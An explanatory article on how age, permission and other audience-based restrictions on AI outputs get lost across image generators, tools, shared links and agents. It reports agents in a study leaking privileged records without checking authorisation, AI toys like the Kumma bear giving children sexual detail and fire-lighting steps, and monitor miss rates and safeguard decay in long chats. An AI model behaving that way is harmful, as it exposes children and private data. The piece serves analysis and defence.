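# Keeping audience-dependent restrictions on AI outputs in force across tools, image generators, shared links and other agents

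## What is an audience-dependent restriction, and how does it get lost?

An audience-dependent restriction is a rule that allows an AI system's output for some recipients and forbids or alters it for others. Chatbots apply such rules to teenagers, office assistants to staff who lack access to a file, and AI companies to members of the public who ask for help that a vetted laboratory could get. The service usually applies the rule once, to the account that made the request. The output then passes to other programs and people, often without the restriction attached.

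Suppose an adult asks an assistant for a gory illustrated horror story. The assistant's service checks the account, finds that it belongs to an adult and allows the request. The assistant gets the pictures from an image generator, a separate model that turns written descriptions into images. The adult then sends some friends a shared link, a web address that lets other people open the stored conversation. One of them posts the link in a group chat, where a 15-year-old opens it. The 15-year-old has to present a short story at school and gives the link to another agent (an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as reading files or sending messages), which summarises the story for the class. The service was right that the user was an adult, and nobody lied or broke into anything, but the story still reached a 15-year-old and, in summary, a class of teenagers.

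A recipient is the person or agent that receives an output, who may not be the one who asked for it. The audience attribute is the fact about a recipient on which the rule turns, in this case age. Four kinds of restriction are common:

- Age. A service writes graphic violence for adults and tones it down for minors, as a product like ChatGPT for Teens is meant to do.
- Organisational permission. An assistant may quote the salary file to the head of personnel, and may not quote it to a colleague who cannot open that file.
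- Vetted professional status. A company gives detailed help with pathogens or software exploits to laboratories and security firms it has checked, and refuses everyone else.
- Jurisdiction. Some outputs are lawful in one country and unlawful in the next, so the recipient's location decides.

### What has to hold at every hop

A hop is one transfer of content from one component, service or person to the next. For a restriction to hold across a hop, three conditions have to be true:

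1. The rule arrives with the content, or the receiving side can look it up.
2. The receiving side has the recipient's audience attribute.
3. Some component has a duty to compare the two, and the power to block or change the content.

An enforcement point is the place where that comparison happens. Security engineers call the strict form of this requirement "complete mediation". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines it as requiring a reference monitor, the component that permits or rejects actions under a policy, to validate every request, with no way to bypass the check. A line in the prompt asking the model to be careful would not qualify, because the paper treats the model as an untrusted part of the system.

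In the horror story, the conditions fail at different places:

| Hop | Does the rule arrive? | Is the recipient's age available? | Does anything have to compare them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant to image generator | No. The prompt describes a picture and omits the reason for allowing it | No. The generator sees a request from the assistant | No. A general filter treats all callers alike |
| Shared link to the 15-year-old | Perhaps. The service still stores the conversation and the maker's age | No. The page opens without a sign-in | No |
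| Story page to the summarising agent | No. The page shows text and pictures only | Perhaps, from the teenager's own account | No |
| Summarising agent to the class | No. The summary is new text | Yes. The school has every pupil's age on file | No |

The missing rule does no harm at the image generator, because the person waiting for the pictures is an adult. But the pictures come back without the condition under which the service allowed them, which causes harm once someone shares the link. The school has all the ages but hasn't received the rule that it needs to apply to them.

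Agents do not necessarily check an attribute just because it is available. *EAIR* (2026), a study of interaction risks among AI agents in companies, tested this in a delegation scenario. A specialist agent with a privileged tool receives a request from another agent, but the request does not include the limits of the requester's authorisation. The specialist can query a channel that returns the requester's authenticated identity and scope. Agents used that channel in six of 90 episodes, which covered ten models and scenarios in personnel, finance and security. In all six, they had already read the privileged record, and no specialist used the reply to limit what it disclosed. The researchers made the scenario vulnerable by design, telling the specialist to trust its peers and giving the tool no field-by-field access control, so the figures do not estimate how often real companies leak. They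 are good evidence that capable models will mostly not check a requester's authorisation even when a single query would return it, and that they may not act on the result when they do check.

Losses also compound. If each of five independent hops preserves the rule 90% of the time, the rule survives all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Raising that to 90% would require each hop to preserve the rule about 97.9% of the time. These figures assume independence for convenience. Without it, survival could range from 50%, if each hop fails on a different tenth of the content, to 90%, if all five fail on the same tenth. Actual pipelines can do worse than 50%, because a hop whose file format has no field for the rule will drop it every time, however reliable the other four are.

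### Carrying the rule, or checking again

There are two broad strategies. One is to carry the rule with the content, in a document label, in signed provenance metadata such as C2PA, or in a watermark (a signal inside the pixels, sound or wording). Every hop then has to preserve the rule, and the last one has to enforce it. The other is to check again at delivery, where the content reaches the person who will see it. The multiplication above no longer applies, because only the delivery check matters, but that check has to detect from the content alone that a restriction exists.

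A fresh check at delivery is feasible for the horror story, because a classifier can recognise gore from the picture alone. It is close to hopeless for a salary, since nothing about the number 84,000 indicates who may read it. Fresh checks therefore suit age rules much better than organisational permissions. Professional vetting falls somewhere between, because a classifier can often recognise a dangerous laboratory protocol from its content, but the reader's vetted status has to come from a record elsewhere. Under either strategy, the system needs a separate source for the recipient's attribute, such as age or vetted status.

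A compromise is to keep the rule on a server and attach only a pointer to the content. Park and Sandhu (2002), in *Originator Control in Usage Control*, distinguish an "embedded" set of usage rights, which is bound to a document and travels with it, from an "external" set, which can travel separately. An external rule is easier to change after release, but if the pointer is removed or the server goes offline, the receiving program must either refuse everyone or admit everyone.

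A restriction can be lost by accident or removed deliberately, and the difference matters whichever strategy a designer picks. Accidental loss happens when a messaging app recompresses a picture and discards its metadata, or when an agent pastes a paragraph into an email without the source file's label. A 15-year-old removes a restriction deliberately by cropping off an "18+" banner, or by asking for the story in other words so that a filter will miss it. Metadata that every cooperating program preserves works well against accidents, but anyone who wants to delete it can do so in seconds.

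An error rate also means something different when a user is deliberately trying to get past a restriction. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a probabilistic monitor might correctly deny unauthorised access 99% of the time and still leave 1% for an attacker to exploit. An ordinary user who makes an unauthorised request by accident gets past such a monitor one time in a hundred. Somebody who makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting past at least once, and somebody who searches for weak spots should do better. Pretschner, Hilty and Basin (2006), in *Distributed Usage Control*, expected the first controls on data after release to appear in settings such as banks, mobile phone networks and national administrations, partly because some of the parties there could be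 presumed to break rules by mistake.

### Older versions of the problem

Most of this problem predates language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it passed none of the data back to its owner. His list of possible leaks starts with plain ones, such as writing a file the owner can collect later, and ends with a program that varies its load on the machine so that another program can read the pattern. He sorted these into storage, legitimate channels (the bill for the service can encode data) and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but he judged that impractical. He instead proposed a rule of transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless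 the customer trusts it. The horror story violates this rule at its first hop, where an assistant working under an age restriction calls a generator that has none.

Lampson also noticed that a program that computes a wrong answer gives the customer evidence of the error, while a program that leaks usually leaves no sign. Lost restrictions are similarly hard to notice; for example, the adult who shared the link will probably never hear about the class.

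Confinement keeps information in, but an audience-dependent restriction has to let it out to the right people, so originator control is a closer model. United States intelligence agencies mark some documents ORCON, and *ICPG 710.1*, guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires the originator's advance permission for any further dissemination. The guidance bases that decision on the intended recipient's mission need, so it depends much more on the next reader than on the person passing the document on. In the electronic version that Park and Sandhu describe, the restriction also applies to derived objects, including a new document that contains part of the old one, and only the originator can change who has which rights. Inside one organisation, a central authority can enforce this by checking each onward transfer against a list. Outside it, Park and Sandhu had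 to assume that every recipient's computer had tamper-resistant viewing software and every reader had a signed licence. They conceded that making such software trustworthy on a hostile machine was "still not easy".

Sticky policies replace the central list with cryptography. Karjoth, Schunter and Waidner had proposed in 2002 that privacy preferences should flow with personal data, without specifying a strong way to attach them. Pearson and Casassa Mont, in *Sticky Policies*, supply one:

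1. The sender writes a policy and encrypts the data under a fresh key K.
2. The sender joins K to a hash of the policy (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text), encrypts the pair so that only a trust authority can open it, and signs the result.
3. The recipient, who now holds locked data and no key, forwards the policy package to the authority.
4. The authority checks whether the recipient satisfies the policy, logs any promises the recipient makes, and releases K.

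A patient could use this to limit a medical record to research teams, and to require deletion after three years and a notice each time somebody passes it on. Carelessness alone cannot separate the rule from readable data, because a copy is unreadable without the authority's approval. Pearson and Casassa Mont say that decryption breaks the binding, after which the authorised party can act against the policy. This is a serious limitation for AI systems, since an ordinary language model needs the plain text to summarise it.

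Usage control covers what happens after release. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) describes how classic access control checks a request once, before granting it, and then lets access continue without further checks. Park and Sandhu's model allows decisions both before and during use, based on attributes of the person and the object, obligations the user has to fulfil, and conditions in the surrounding system. A shared link that stays open for a year after one age check follows the older pattern they wanted to replace.

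Pretschner and colleagues grade obligations by how far a provider can enforce them. The provider can control some outright. For others, it can only observe breaches and penalise them, which they compare to traffic cameras that cannot stop a driver from running a red light but do allow the police to issue a fine. The remaining obligations rest on trust. "Do not show this to anyone under 18" falls into all three groups as a picture moves from place to place. The service can control who sees the picture inside its own app. It might observe a breach on an outside site if the picture carries a watermark that identifies the source of the copy. Once a friend has saved the picture to a phone, the service has to trust the friend to follow the restriction.

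### What the rule has to say

A restriction can arrive intact and still be too vague to apply. Privacy theory gives the fullest account of what a restriction must specify. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that adequate protection depends on the norms of the setting in which information moves. Nissenbaum (2019) later listed, in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, five parameters that decide whether a flow is proper: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms of the transfer, such as consent or confidence. For example, a diagnosis may go from patient to physician, but the same diagnosis may not go on to an employer. A description that omits any of the five parameters is ambiguous. By this standard, the document label "Confidential" is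 a poor rule because it omits the recipient and the terms.

*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique of the theory, calls it a dominant theory of privacy, if not the dominant one, among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. The theory fits some audience-dependent restrictions better than others. Sharing a salary affects the interests of the person who earns it, but the horror story has no such subject, and its age rule exists to protect the recipient.

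Li, Sun and colleagues show in *1-2-3 Check* that a language model can fail to adjust what it shares when the recipients change. In one of their tasks, three people discuss a secret about a colleague along with some public matters. The colleague then joins, and the model has to write a meeting summary that gives everyone the public information without revealing the secret. GPT-4o working alone leaked the secret in 23% of runs and omitted public information in 12%. When the instructions made it list the events and classify each as private or public before writing, leaks fell to 2% but omissions rose to 32.5%. These rates are dated because GPT-4o is now an old model, but they show that reducing leaks can lead a model to withhold content from people who should have it, which is also a failure of the restriction.

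Some recent agent designs specify the terms almost as fully as Nissenbaum would like. *MNC* (2026) attaches a contract to each disclosure, naming its purpose, recipient, permitted fields, expiry time and permitted onward destinations, and whether anyone may write it to memory. A monitor checks the contract before release. Under a contract for scheduling a meeting, the coordinating agent learns only two things from the calendar, whether a slot is feasible and which slot was chosen. *DelegateGuard* (2026) argues that labels on data should work alongside capabilities, which are transferable grants of authority. A label restricts where data may move, while a capability also records who holds the authority, for what purpose, and whether someone has revoked it.

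### Why paraphrase defeats a rule attached to a file

Labels, signed metadata and sticky policies all attach to a file or a package of data. A language model reads the text and writes different text into a different file. The new text is related to the old only by its meaning, so the label does not carry over. When the agent summarises the horror story, the summary has no adults-only label unless some component adds one, even if the original page had a perfect, signed label.

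Searching the new text for pieces of the old does not help much either. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) notes that pattern matching misses paraphrased disclosures, and uses another model to score whether a passage means the same as a protected value. That model needs labelled examples to set its threshold. The paper also describes how connections between agents add recipients. Because agents share memory and message one another, a value disclosed once can reach more agents, whether or not the original disclosure was proper.

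To survive paraphrase, the rule has to be attached to the information itself. In practice, the system around the model must record what the model has read and who may see each piece, for instance in a list called a reader set. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that this is hard because language models mix all their inputs, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell which source a given sentence came from. A cautious system can give the output the strictest label of anything the model read. But if an agent has read the horror story and a weather report, its forecast would then be restricted to adults even if it contained nothing from the story.

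Inheritance is also not always correct in principle. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms that govern a piece of data are sufficient for whatever someone infers from it, and the horror story raises a similar doubt. The age rule was about gore, so a bloodless outline of the plot may suit a class of 15-year-olds, and a label copied from the original would keep it from them for no reason. Security engineers handle such cases by declassification, an authorised decision to loosen the label, which requires a person or program able to tell that the gore is gone.

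## Does the restriction reach image generators, tools and products built on a model?

A service can crudely apply an age restriction to an image generator by switching the generator off for a teenager's account. OpenAI documents such a switch for ChatGPT, but does not document whether the filters that check individual images take the user's age into account. Outside tools and products built on a model mostly need their own restrictions, because the company running the model may know which developer is sending a request but nothing about the person who receives the answer.

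### From request to finished picture

Suppose the 15-year-old had asked ChatGPT for the illustrated horror story directly. A request for a picture goes through roughly five steps, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the company's current image models, describes checks at three of them (the first, third and fifth):

1. The service runs the request past a language model, which can refuse it under OpenAI's policies.
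2. The chat model writes a prompt for the image tool, often adding detail that the user left out.
3. A separate safety model, the monitor, reads all the text and images going into the generator and can stop the job.
4. The generator draws the picture.
5. The monitor examines the finished picture and can block it before the user sees it.

The account record holds the user's age. To apply a rule for teenagers throughout, the service would have to pass an age category from that record to the first check, and then alongside the prompt to the monitor, which needs it before and after the image is generated. The generator would not need it. The category is safest in a separate field that the service fills in from the account. If it were in the prompt, a chat model might drop it when rewriting the prompt, and "for a 15-year-old" might produce a picture of a 15-year-old.

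A permission flag would have to follow the same route and return with the image. For example, a bar chart of salaries needs the salary file's list of permitted readers attached to the image file.

Checking the prompt takes less compute than checking the image, but it misses more. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of both checks on the previous model. OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images, used an automated grader to identify the images that broke its policy, and counted how many of them each check would have stopped. It also ran the prompts, some of them repeatedly, in a thinking mode, where the model reasons and can search the web before drawing.

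| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
| Share the prompt check flagged | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share the picture check flagged | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share at least one check flagged | 96.1% | 87.5% |

In standard mode, 129 forbidden pictures came from prompts that had passed the prompt check, and only the picture check flagged them. A prompt doesn't specify most of what a picture shows. For example, "A man lying on a red kitchen floor" may produce red tiles or blood, and a filter that checks only the prompt can't determine which.

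The prompt check did much worse in thinking mode, where it missed more than half. This is probably partly because the model adds material it has looked up or worked out, so the user's words determine less of the picture. OpenAI also trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures, so the bad pictures that remain may come from the prompts that are hardest to recognise.

A filter that takes text as input misses words drawn inside a picture, because after step 4 the letters are pixels. The words may not be in the prompt either, since someone who asks for a poster explaining a process leaves the model to write the explanation. For Images 2.0, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine pictures such as infographics about dangerous substances, and the expert judged a few accurate enough to potentially help a novice. For Images 2.5, OpenAI treated the image generator as another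 way to get written answers. It had the model write its reasoning and answer inside an image, then graded the answer with the criteria it uses for text. Neither of the new models reached the company's "High" capability threshold for biology or hacking.

OpenAI responded with a biology policy for images, which the monitor applies to all of the image generator's inputs and outputs. The system cards describe no exemption for vetted laboratories. The restriction reaches the image generator because it no longer depends on the audience.

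A service could do the same with age and apply the teenager's rule to everybody, but it would then refuse some requests that are acceptable for adults. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives an idea of how many, although it describes an older generator. On prompts from human testers trying to cause trouble, adding refusals by the chat model raised the share of safe outcomes from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of acceptable requests that the system fulfilled from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts resembling ordinary use, the share of acceptable requests fulfilled fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. Stricter rules therefore mainly affect borderline requests, such as an adult's request for a gory illustration.

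### What OpenAI documents about under-18 accounts

In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI wrote that it sought to limit users it believed to be under 18 from creating some kinds of age-inappropriate images, and that these users had additional protections concerning self-harm and extremism. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 contain nothing about under-18 accounts. The 2.5 card mentions evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors", but doesn't specify whether the minors are the users or the people in the pictures.

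In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced that the company had begun adding evaluations for under-18s to its system cards, covering subjects including violence and sexual content. The Images 2.5 card, published three weeks later, has none. Its error rates measure breaches of the general policy. GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models, showed the user a forbidden picture for 1.09% of prompts designed to produce one, and for 0.64% of those about violence and gore. The 2025 version of the general policy generally allowed violence in fiction. If OpenAI still allows it, a bloody illustration for a story would count as a success in this test even if the service had shown it to a 15-year-old.

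OpenAI's help pages describe two more settings. *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists image generation as on by default for a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, and the parent can turn it off. *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting, on by default for all teen accounts, that makes responses more cautious about gore, sexual roleplay and similar subjects. That page does not mention images. The setting could plausibly also affect the prompts the chat model sends to the image generator, but OpenAI's documentation does not establish that the monitor receives the setting.

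The image switch is the more dependable of the two, because no later component has to know the user's age if the account cannot make pictures at all. But it also blocks diagrams for biology homework, and it depends on the link between the accounts, which the teenager can end at any time (the parent gets a notice). Some changed settings also apply only to new conversations, so if a parent tightens a rule in the evening, the afternoon's chat may still follow the old one.

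### What a tool learns about the user

Many assistants call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. Each tool has a schema that lists the arguments it accepts, such as a search term or a date. The model fills in the arguments and the assistant's software sends them. A basic call does not require the user's age, so the tool receives it only if the tool's maker has defined an argument for it or the assistant's software adds it separately. Having the software add it is better because a user can prompt the model to enter the wrong value.

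Organisational permissions carry over to a tool more easily than age restrictions do. When a user signs in to a tool, the sign-in identifies their account there, and the tool can apply the permissions it already has on file. It can apply an age restriction the same way only if its operator has a record of the user's age. For example, in Health, a ChatGPT feature that connects to outside health data, a teenager has to sign in to each data source, and OpenAI warns that some sources may not accept teenagers or may require a parent's permission. In those cases the outside company enforces its own age rule from its own records, so ChatGPT does not have to pass along the user's age.

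Sending an age category with every call would extend the restriction to tools without such records, but it would also tell every tool maker which users are children. That would reduce those users' privacy, and some operators would have no use for the information. Alternatively, each tool maker could declare the youngest audience its tool suits, and the assistant would refuse to call an adult tool for a teenager. The user's age would then stay with the company that already holds it, but a single age rating is too coarse for a tool that returns both cartoons and crime-scene photographs.

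A parent who turns off "Codex network access" in ChatGPT's settings stops code that ChatGPT runs from connecting to online services, but the setting does not control search, plugins, apps or the built-in cloud browser. To keep a teenager's account away from outside content, the parent has to know that these are separate routes.

### The Kumma teddy bear

A product built through an API (application programming interface) is further removed. The developer pays for access, and their software exchanges text with the model. The provider sees the developer's account, and any age check is up to the developer.

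Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from FoloToy, is the best-documented failure of this arrangement. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought Kumma and three other AI toys in 2025 and described its tests in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One toy could not stay online, so the researchers fully tested three: Kumma, a small robot called Miko 3, and Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the xAI chatbot. They asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to 5 on Miko 3 and Grok, but Kumma had no age setting.

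Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could select other models through a web page. On the default model, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. In brief exchanges it tended to offer a little information about mature subjects and then change the topic, but in long ones it discussed sexual practices in explicit detail and introduced some that the researchers had not mentioned. It also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match when running Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral AI.

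PIRG presented these answers as a sample and did not calculate a failure rate. The researchers persistently steered some conversations and acknowledged that a child would be unlikely to ask the questions the same way. The results still show that nothing reliably stopped the adult material once the subject came up.

The other toys show that knowing the age is not enough either. Miko 3, set for a five-year-old, suggested looking for matches in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace. But it usually referred mature questions to a grown-up, and it retained little or nothing from one prompt to the next, so the researchers could not lead it gradually towards a forbidden subject. Curio's rocket kept to its limits on mature subjects even in long conversations. All three toys ran on commercially available language models, so the difference probably came largely from what the toymakers had built around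 the models.

### Can an instruction to the model replace the flag?

Developers usually describe the audience in a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation, such as "You are talking to a child; never discuss sex or weapons." This is easy to do, and it describes the user of a talking teddy bear reasonably well. It works less well for a homework app that parents and children share, because one fixed sentence cannot describe both. Even when the description is right, the model has to keep following it for as long as the child keeps talking.

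*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured how well models keep following instructions as a conversation gets longer, using 4,416 trials on 12 models from eight providers. In each trial, the model helped to investigate a fault in a web application. At the second turn it read a file containing three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed write-up, and a program checked it against these rules.

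The study's headline result is that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. Those figures describe one model, Mistral Large 3, and one rule, the ban on bullet points, in trials without extra tools loaded. Each rests on 30 trials, which leaves a margin of roughly 16 percentage points either way. Gamage recorded rule-by-rule results over time for only four of the 12 models, and they differ a great deal:

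| Share of write-ups without bullet points, no extra tools | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% | 27% | 10% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 60% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time, so a developer who monitored only that rule would have noticed nothing wrong. But its compliance with the ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53% by turn 25, while its compliance with the bans on the word "however" and on the first person hardly fell. For the remaining eight models, the results show only whether a write-up broke at least one rule. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one in every trial at every depth, so its failure rate did not change with depth.

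There are two more reasons not to apply the 73% and 33% directly to a toy. The rules came from a file the model read during the conversation, and a model may follow a system prompt more reliably. They were also arbitrary rules of style, whereas providers train their models to avoid sexual content with children, and Gamage acknowledges that nobody has tested whether more meaningful prohibitions decay at the same rate. On the other hand, PIRG's researchers were trying to wear down Kumma's safeguards, and the study did not attempt this with its model. Murray and colleagues quote OpenAI's admission, from August 2025, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

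It is not yet known why prohibitions fade. Gamage favors the explanation that accumulated text draws the model's attention away from the rule. Another possibility is that the model copies its earlier answers. Each answer that follows a requirement gives the model a visible example to copy, while following a prohibition leaves no such example. Once the model breaks a prohibition, that answer stays in the conversation and can be copied too. If this copying matters, one explicit answer from an AI teddy bear would make the next more likely.

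Gamage recommends restating prohibitions before they weaken, at least every ten turns for Mistral Large 3 and every seven for Qwen 3.5. This is easy to do, but none of the study's three experimental conditions tested it. A separate filter that checks each answer before the toy speaks it would depend less on the length of the conversation, and it could apply rules for children even if the main model had stopped following them. The filter would still need a definition of what is unsuitable at a given age. OpenAI has published teen-safety policies that developers can use with its gpt-oss-safeguard classifier, but a five-year-old with a teddy bear would need stricter ones.

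### Contracts and monitoring

When PIRG asked OpenAI why it let toymakers use models that it did not offer to children under 13, the company pointed to its usage policies, which require developers to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to sexual or violent content. It also said it gives developers some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. This division of labour makes sense, since FoloToy knew it was selling a teddy bear and could have tested it as PIRG did.

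The contract did let OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access, a power that gives a provider real leverage over a product whose users it never sees. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its findings, and Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught* reported that FoloToy then stopped selling all its products while it carried out a safety audit.

OpenAI took no public action against FoloToy until a consumer group had bought the teddy bear and talked to it, which reflects poorly on the monitoring. Violations are hard to detect partly because an explanation of bondage may be acceptable in an adult's conversation, so the provider has to know that the text is coming from a teddy bear. It could check the system prompt, where the developer may well have said so, or ask at sign-up. A search for "AI toys" on Amazon returned more than 2,000 results, according to a letter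 about AI toys from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), and with that many products, waiting for outside testers is a poor plan.

A suspension also covers only one supplier's models. The match-lighting instructions came from a Mistral model, so OpenAI's decision could not have prevented them. FoloToy put Kumma back on sale after about a week. Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 listed as options on the bear's web page, but according to Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows*, neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access. A parent buying the bear that month could not have been sure which company's rules applied to it.

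*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reported that when PIRG retested the bear in December 2025, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes. FoloToy had changed its moderation and possibly also the model, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. Other toys continued to fail. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that rates media for families, judged 27% of the outputs in its own tests of AI toys unsuitable for children, although every product it tested had guardrails on sensitive topics.

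Futurism's *Model Behavior* reported that when PIRG tested the sign-up process in March 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Google's terms for its Gemini API prohibit use in children's products, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, yet PIRG built a simulated teddy bear on Google's platform. Anthropic was the only provider to ask whether the product was for minors, but NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reported that PIRG could build the bear on Anthropic's platform too.

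## Who can open a shared link?

Anyone with the address can open a typical shared link, and the service storing the content may have no information about that person. Links that require a sign-in can enforce an organisation's permissions well, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not document any age check for people who read a shared ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude conversation.

### How the address grants access

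A service creates and opens a basic shared link in three steps:

1. The maker presses "Share", and the service saves a snapshot of the conversation.
2. The service generates a long random string and builds a web address from it.
3. When a browser requests that address, the service finds the matching snapshot and sends it.

The third step requires no name, account or age. The request reveals the browser's IP address, which gives a rough location, so a service could apply a rule that depends on the viewer's jurisdiction. A viewer can disguise that location with a virtual private network.

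The random string protects well against guessing. With 122 random bits, as in one common identifier format, there are about 5 × 10³⁶ possible strings. Even if a service had a billion live links, a guesser would need about 5 × 10²⁷ attempts on average to find one. But the string doesn't protect against forwarding, and the service keeps no record of who holds the link. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*, a help page for its chatbot Claude, warns that a link is public even if its maker sent it to only one person.

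Shared content can have quite different audiences:

- An unlisted link works for anyone who has the address, but no public page lists it.
- A public page is one that strangers can come across while browsing. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) gives the example of Meta's AI app, whose users put conversations on a public feed in June 2025, seemingly by accident.
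- An indexed page also appears in a search engine's results, so strangers can find it by searching for its subject.
- A sign-in link opens only for accounts that the maker or an organisation has permitted.

A page shared through an unlisted link can become public without its maker doing anything, because any recipient can post the link on a forum. A search engine may then index the page.

### Programs that open links

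When someone pastes a link into a group chat, the messaging app often sends a program called a preview bot to fetch the page, before anyone clicks, and show a title or picture from it. Everyone in the group sees the preview, including members who never open the link. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* warns that the title of a shared task may appear this way. A service can avoid the problem by giving preview bots a generic title and no image.

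Crawlers are programs that search engines and archives use to collect pages. Site owners commonly use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers not to fetch certain pages, or a noindex instruction, sent with the page, to ask search engines not to list it. Using the first can stop the second from working. According to MDN's *X-Robots-Tag header*, a reference page for web developers, a crawler that obeys robots.txt never fetches the blocked page and so never detects the noindex instruction. The search engine may still list the page if another page links to it.

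In *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*, Southern (2026) found this combination on Claude's share pages after shared chats had appeared in Google.

### Shared conversations in search results

The Claude exposure of July 2026 followed two larger ones. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reports that search engines had indexed shared conversations from ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

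ChatGPT users had to opt in to make a shared conversation discoverable, and they saw a disclaimer that it could appear in search results. Google still indexed more than 4,500 conversations, some of them highly personal. A year later, *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) put the ChatGPT total at almost 100,000. OpenAI withdrew the feature, calling it a short-lived experiment that "introduced too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things".

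Grok's share button had no such disclaimer. xAI automatically published the links on Grok's website, and search engines indexed more than 370,000 conversations. These included medical questions, business details and at least one password. Some also contained material that xAI's own terms prohibited, such as instructions for making an illegal drug. xAI did not immediately respond to Nolan's request for comment.

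ChatGPT and Grok differed in their users and in how they published links, so the much larger number for Grok does not show how well a disclaimer works. But the ChatGPT case shows that thousands of people can accept a warning without understanding, or perhaps remembering, what it means.

Reddit users found that a Google search restricted to the address of Claude's share pages returned a long list of chats. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* counted at least 200 and reported that Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo also listed them. Claude had told users that "anyone with the link" could view a chat, but had not clearly warned them that search engines might list it. At least one chat contained explicit material, which a teenager could have found through Google.

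Anthropic and Google each put responsibility for the indexing on someone else. In statements to Horne (*Ever shared a Claude chat?*, 2026), Anthropic argued that nobody could discover the links unless users shared them, and Google replied that site owners control whether search engines may index their pages. Both statements can be true, since a recipient may have posted a link on a forum where a crawler found it. But Anthropic could have prevented the indexing much more easily than a user who had sent a chat to one friend.

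It is unclear which controls Anthropic had in place before the exposure. TechSpot reported that the company appeared to have used them only afterwards. But MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* quotes an Anthropic spokesman as saying in 2025, after Claude chats had appeared in search results on an earlier occasion, that the company was actively blocking search engines' crawlers. If that block was still in place in 2026, it could have prevented crawlers from reading any noindex instruction on the pages.

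The clean-up was also uneven. On the Monday after the discovery, Axios could no longer find Claude chats on Google but could still find artifacts (documents and small apps that people make with Claude). Nolan found that many of the exposed chat links still opened for anyone who already had them, because removing a page from search results makes it harder to find but does not disable its link.

### Grok's different rules on X and on its own site

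xAI has two rules about sexual images that are easy to confuse. It permits some sexual content involving imaginary adults, which makes the viewer's age relevant. It also prohibits explicit images of real people made without their consent, and that rule applies to every viewer. In early 2026, how strictly it enforced either depended largely on where someone used Grok.

Users could ask for a picture by mentioning @Grok in a post on X, the social network under the same ownership, which published the result by default. They could also use Grok's own website and app, where the image tool is called Grok Imagine. In late 2025, people increasingly used the first method to undress women in photographs. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European research group, measured what happened when X intervened:

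| Date | Event or measurement |
|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | 53% of people's images in a sample of 20,000 showed minimal attire |
| 9 January | X limited image generation to paying subscribers |
| 13 to 14 January | The share with minimal attire was below 10% |
| 15 January | X announced measures to stop @Grok making intimate images of people |

A paywall alone probably doesn't explain such a large fall, because paying users could have kept making the same kinds of request. AI Forensics took the fall as a sign that X had added safeguards. But the figures cover only what @Grok published on X, and they measure what people were shown wearing, not whether they had consented to the images.

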